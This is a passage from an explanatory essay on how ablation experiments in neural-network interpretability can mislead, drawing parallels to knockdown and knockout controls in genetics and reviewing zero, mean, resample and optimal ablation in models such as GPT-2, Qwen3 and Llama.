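The mutation did not significantly change the odds that a surviving adult was a knockdown fly. The odds ratios comparing crosses with and without the mutation were 1.67 (confidence interval 0.94 to 3.0) for one mutant line and 1.02 (0.54 to 1.91) for another. The researchers concluded that the deaths were probably due to off-target effects and not to compensation in the mutants.

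These numbers are compatible with more compensation than the conclusion suggests. *pkm* is on the X chromosome, and only the sons in these crosses lacked it completely, because the daughters inherited a working copy from their fathers. Compensation might therefore have saved only half of the knockdown flies. If the knockdown normally killed 50% of flies, saving all the males would have given an odds ratio of 1.5, inside both intervals. If it normally killed 80%, the ratio would have been 3, well outside the second interval. In this cross, the researchers did not include the gene that strengthens RNA interference, and without it the construct killed only some flies.

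Off-target effects are still the more plausible explanation. Flies lacking both *pkm* and *Wall* also developed normally, so *Wall* was not compensating for the loss of *pkm*.

Knockouts can have side effects too. When Scanlan and Robin used CRISPR to cut *pkm* in the cells of developing flies, the adults could not coordinate their limbs, unlike flies that had inherited a *pkm* mutation. *pkm* lies inside another gene, *nod*, which the cutting may have disrupted.

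The same kind of test gave a different result for the zebrafish gene *slc25a46*, whose mutants resisted both a morpholino and a second dose of the gene-editing reagents. The mutants no longer had the DNA sites that the reagents cut, so their resistance to the second dose showed that the reagents were not simply toxic. Buglo and colleagues also tried another morpholino, which damaged nerves in some mutants, though in fewer mutants than normal fish, so part of its effect was probably toxic.

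### Ablations that change more than their target

A programming error can make an ablation affect the wrong target, much as a reagent can bind to the wrong molecule. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, and the model then multiplies all 768 by a matrix that mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that one natural way to write the code zeroes numbers after this mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

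After this correction, the paper identified the five heads that mattered most on one set of prompts for a copying task. On new prompts, ablating these heads had a clearly larger effect than ablating randomly chosen heads, including ones from the same layers.

Even a correctly aimed intervention can put a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the danger with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It adds up the outputs of three units and answers "A" if the total is above zero. The experimenter tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the two classes to their activations:

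| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The altered inputs have the same totals as natural A inputs, so the experimenter can't detect a problem from the output. But the first altered input gets its whole total from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the intervention has changed the answer through a route the network never normally uses. If the experimenter moves the altered activations to the nearest point in the range spanned by natural A inputs, unit 3 becomes inactive and the answer returns to "B".

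Researchers could easily mistake such a route for a dormant backup, since both are inactive in the intact network and active after an intervention. To tell them apart, researchers can look for ordinary inputs that activate the component. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small pass this test because they also copy names in ordinary text.

Grant and colleagues found that all three popular intervention methods they examined moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, for instance when later layers ignore it. But a change that has no effect on one set of prompts may alter the answer on another, so they recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the activations moved. They also trained one method to keep activations closer to natural ones without losing accuracy, but they caution that this only makes the intervention less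 likely to activate hidden routes through the network.

### Neurons that carry a constant signal

An ablation can also remove something the model needs but the experimenter was not looking for. In the first of Yavuz's two studies, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons that seemed to matter most when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 reduced the correct letter's lead in logits by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

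The group passed several other checks. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and the group also mattered when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the group reduced the lead by 24%. These results alone do not show that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions. The lead changed by only about 1% or less, even when the correct answer to the other question was the opposite letter. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. An activation's typical size was about 2.5, but it typically differed from that neuron's average on the other questions by only 0.12.

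Zeroing had therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, not information about which city was correct. The neurons resemble a brain area that is permissive for a behaviour, meaning that other areas depend on its activity even though that activity carries no specific information. The neurons might still carry information common to all the questions, such as that the answer should be a letter. Testing this would require values from a different kind of prompt.

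In the second study, the neurons that Yavuz selected by zeroing evidently did carry something specific to the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting them to zero typically reduced the model's lead by 1.31 times its original size, and giving them values from another question reduced it by 1.37 times.

### How conclusions depend on the type of ablation

Researchers already had good reason to worry about the choice of ablation. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the correct name's lead over the incorrect one. Resample ablation gave lower percentages. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads gave much higher ones, with a median well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more than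 the full model did.

The type of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. The same paper examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". The model uses one connection only for information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with the same information. Three automated search methods had appeared to miss parts of the circuit because they used or approximated resample ablation, while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the paper redefined the correct circuit using resample ablation, all three found it perfectly.

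Some newer results depend much less on the choice of ablation method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for mathematical word problems. Performance on these problems fell by about 41% under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation, compared with 6% for five random heads.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much zero ablation and mean ablation reduced performance on tests of grammar. The correlation between the two methods' effects was at least 0.988 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but only 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the first five models, average activations were almost zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same values and could hardly have given different results. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero.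 Much of the evidence on self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, so the choice of ablation method matters particularly for that evidence.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to reduce spoofing, the false signals that a replacement value can send. They replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M with A set to a, M)

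Here M is the model, A is the component, and L measures how much the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's. The average is over the inputs for the chosen task. To find a\*, Li and Janson usually start from the component's average output and adjust it step by step to reduce the average L.

Because a\* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Resample ablation, for example, inserts a randomly chosen value, and the average damage over those values cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant, a\*. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the damage that zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond that of a\* to spoofing.

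In the IOI task, this extra damage was large. For the median component in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. In Yavuz's first study, the constants chosen by optimal ablation would probably have been close to the neurons' usual values and done almost no damage.

The result of optimal ablation depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. In the Colosseum example, if every prompt is about Rome and the head always adds 4, the best constant is 4 and ablating the head does no damage. If half the prompts are about Paris and the head adds −4 on those, the best constant is 0, and the gap on the Colosseum prompt falls from 6 to 2. Optimal ablation can show that the head helps the model distinguish Rome from Paris, but it would miss a head that makes the model more likely to name a city on every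 prompt.

The method also allows a\* to be a value the component never naturally produces. A constant might do little damage because it activates a hidden route like the one Grant and colleagues describe, or because it makes backups respond more strongly. Optimal ablation could therefore reduce the error from spoofing while increasing the error from self-repair. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value might give later components some information.

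Low damage follows from how Li and Janson choose the constant, so it is not in itself evidence for the method. Their comparison of circuits is better evidence. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found IOI circuit had 29% less error than the hand-built circuit of the same size. Under the other types of ablation, automatically found circuits had 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one, even with fewer connections. Researchers built that circuit through detailed study of the model, so it probably contains most of the important components, and the other ablations may have made it look much worse than it is.

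### Which biological checks work in networks

Several checks on ablations resemble the geneticist's checks, but some of them cannot do the same job:

| Check in biology | Closest check in a network | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Restoring the component's clean value | Cannot detect side effects |
| Several reagents | Several types of ablation | Useful, but agreement proves less |
| Knockdown in a mutant | The same ablation on unrelated tasks | Useful, but harder to interpret |
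| Control morpholino | Ablating a matched random set | Sound for general damage |
| None | Frozen normalization | Sound for one side effect |

A rescue experiment in fish restores the lost gene product, and it can fail because the reagent's other effects are still there. The same check can't detect an ablation's side effects in a frozen network, because restoring the component's clean value always returns the run to normal. Denoising, which patches a clean value into a corrupted run, can fail, but it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, not whether an ablation had side effects.

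A closer equivalent of rescue would keep the ablation in place and restore only the information that the component supposedly carries. For example, if a head seems to matter because it signals which name is repeated, an experimenter could leave the replacement value in place and add back only the part of the head's output that carries this signal. If the answer did not recover, the ablation must have done something else as well. Adding an equally large vector in another direction would serve as a control, like injecting inactive RNA.

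Using several reagents helps because they share a target but probably not their side effects. Types of ablation can differ in what they remove as well as in their side effects, so disagreement between them does not necessarily mean that one is faulty. In Yavuz's first study, the disagreement showed what kind of signal the neurons carried. Agreement does not rule out self-repair, because later components may compensate under every type of ablation.

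Ablating a component a second time does nothing, so it cannot reveal side effects the way a knockdown can in a mutant that already lacks the gene. Testing the ablation on unrelated tasks is more informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of each. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For circuits of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. These conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation.

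When an ablation harms performance on an unrelated task, the harm may come from losing the component rather than from a side effect, because both tasks may use that component. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits found by one of the methods, and 14 of them were MLP layers, which plausibly perform general computations that many tasks need. Knocking down a gene in a mutant that already lacks the gene's function is easier to interpret, because the effects can't come from losing that function.

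Stainier and colleagues warn that a control morpholino can account for delayed development but cannot show that the experimental morpholino is specific. Random sets have the same limitation, as Yavuz's capital questions show, but they are still necessary because removing almost anything can do some damage. In the grammar tests, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by an average of 7.9%, compared with 5.8% for random units.

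*Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalization factors at their values in the intact model, which is a sound way to test whether rescaling explains a result. With the factors frozen, later components still receive false signals from the replacement value.
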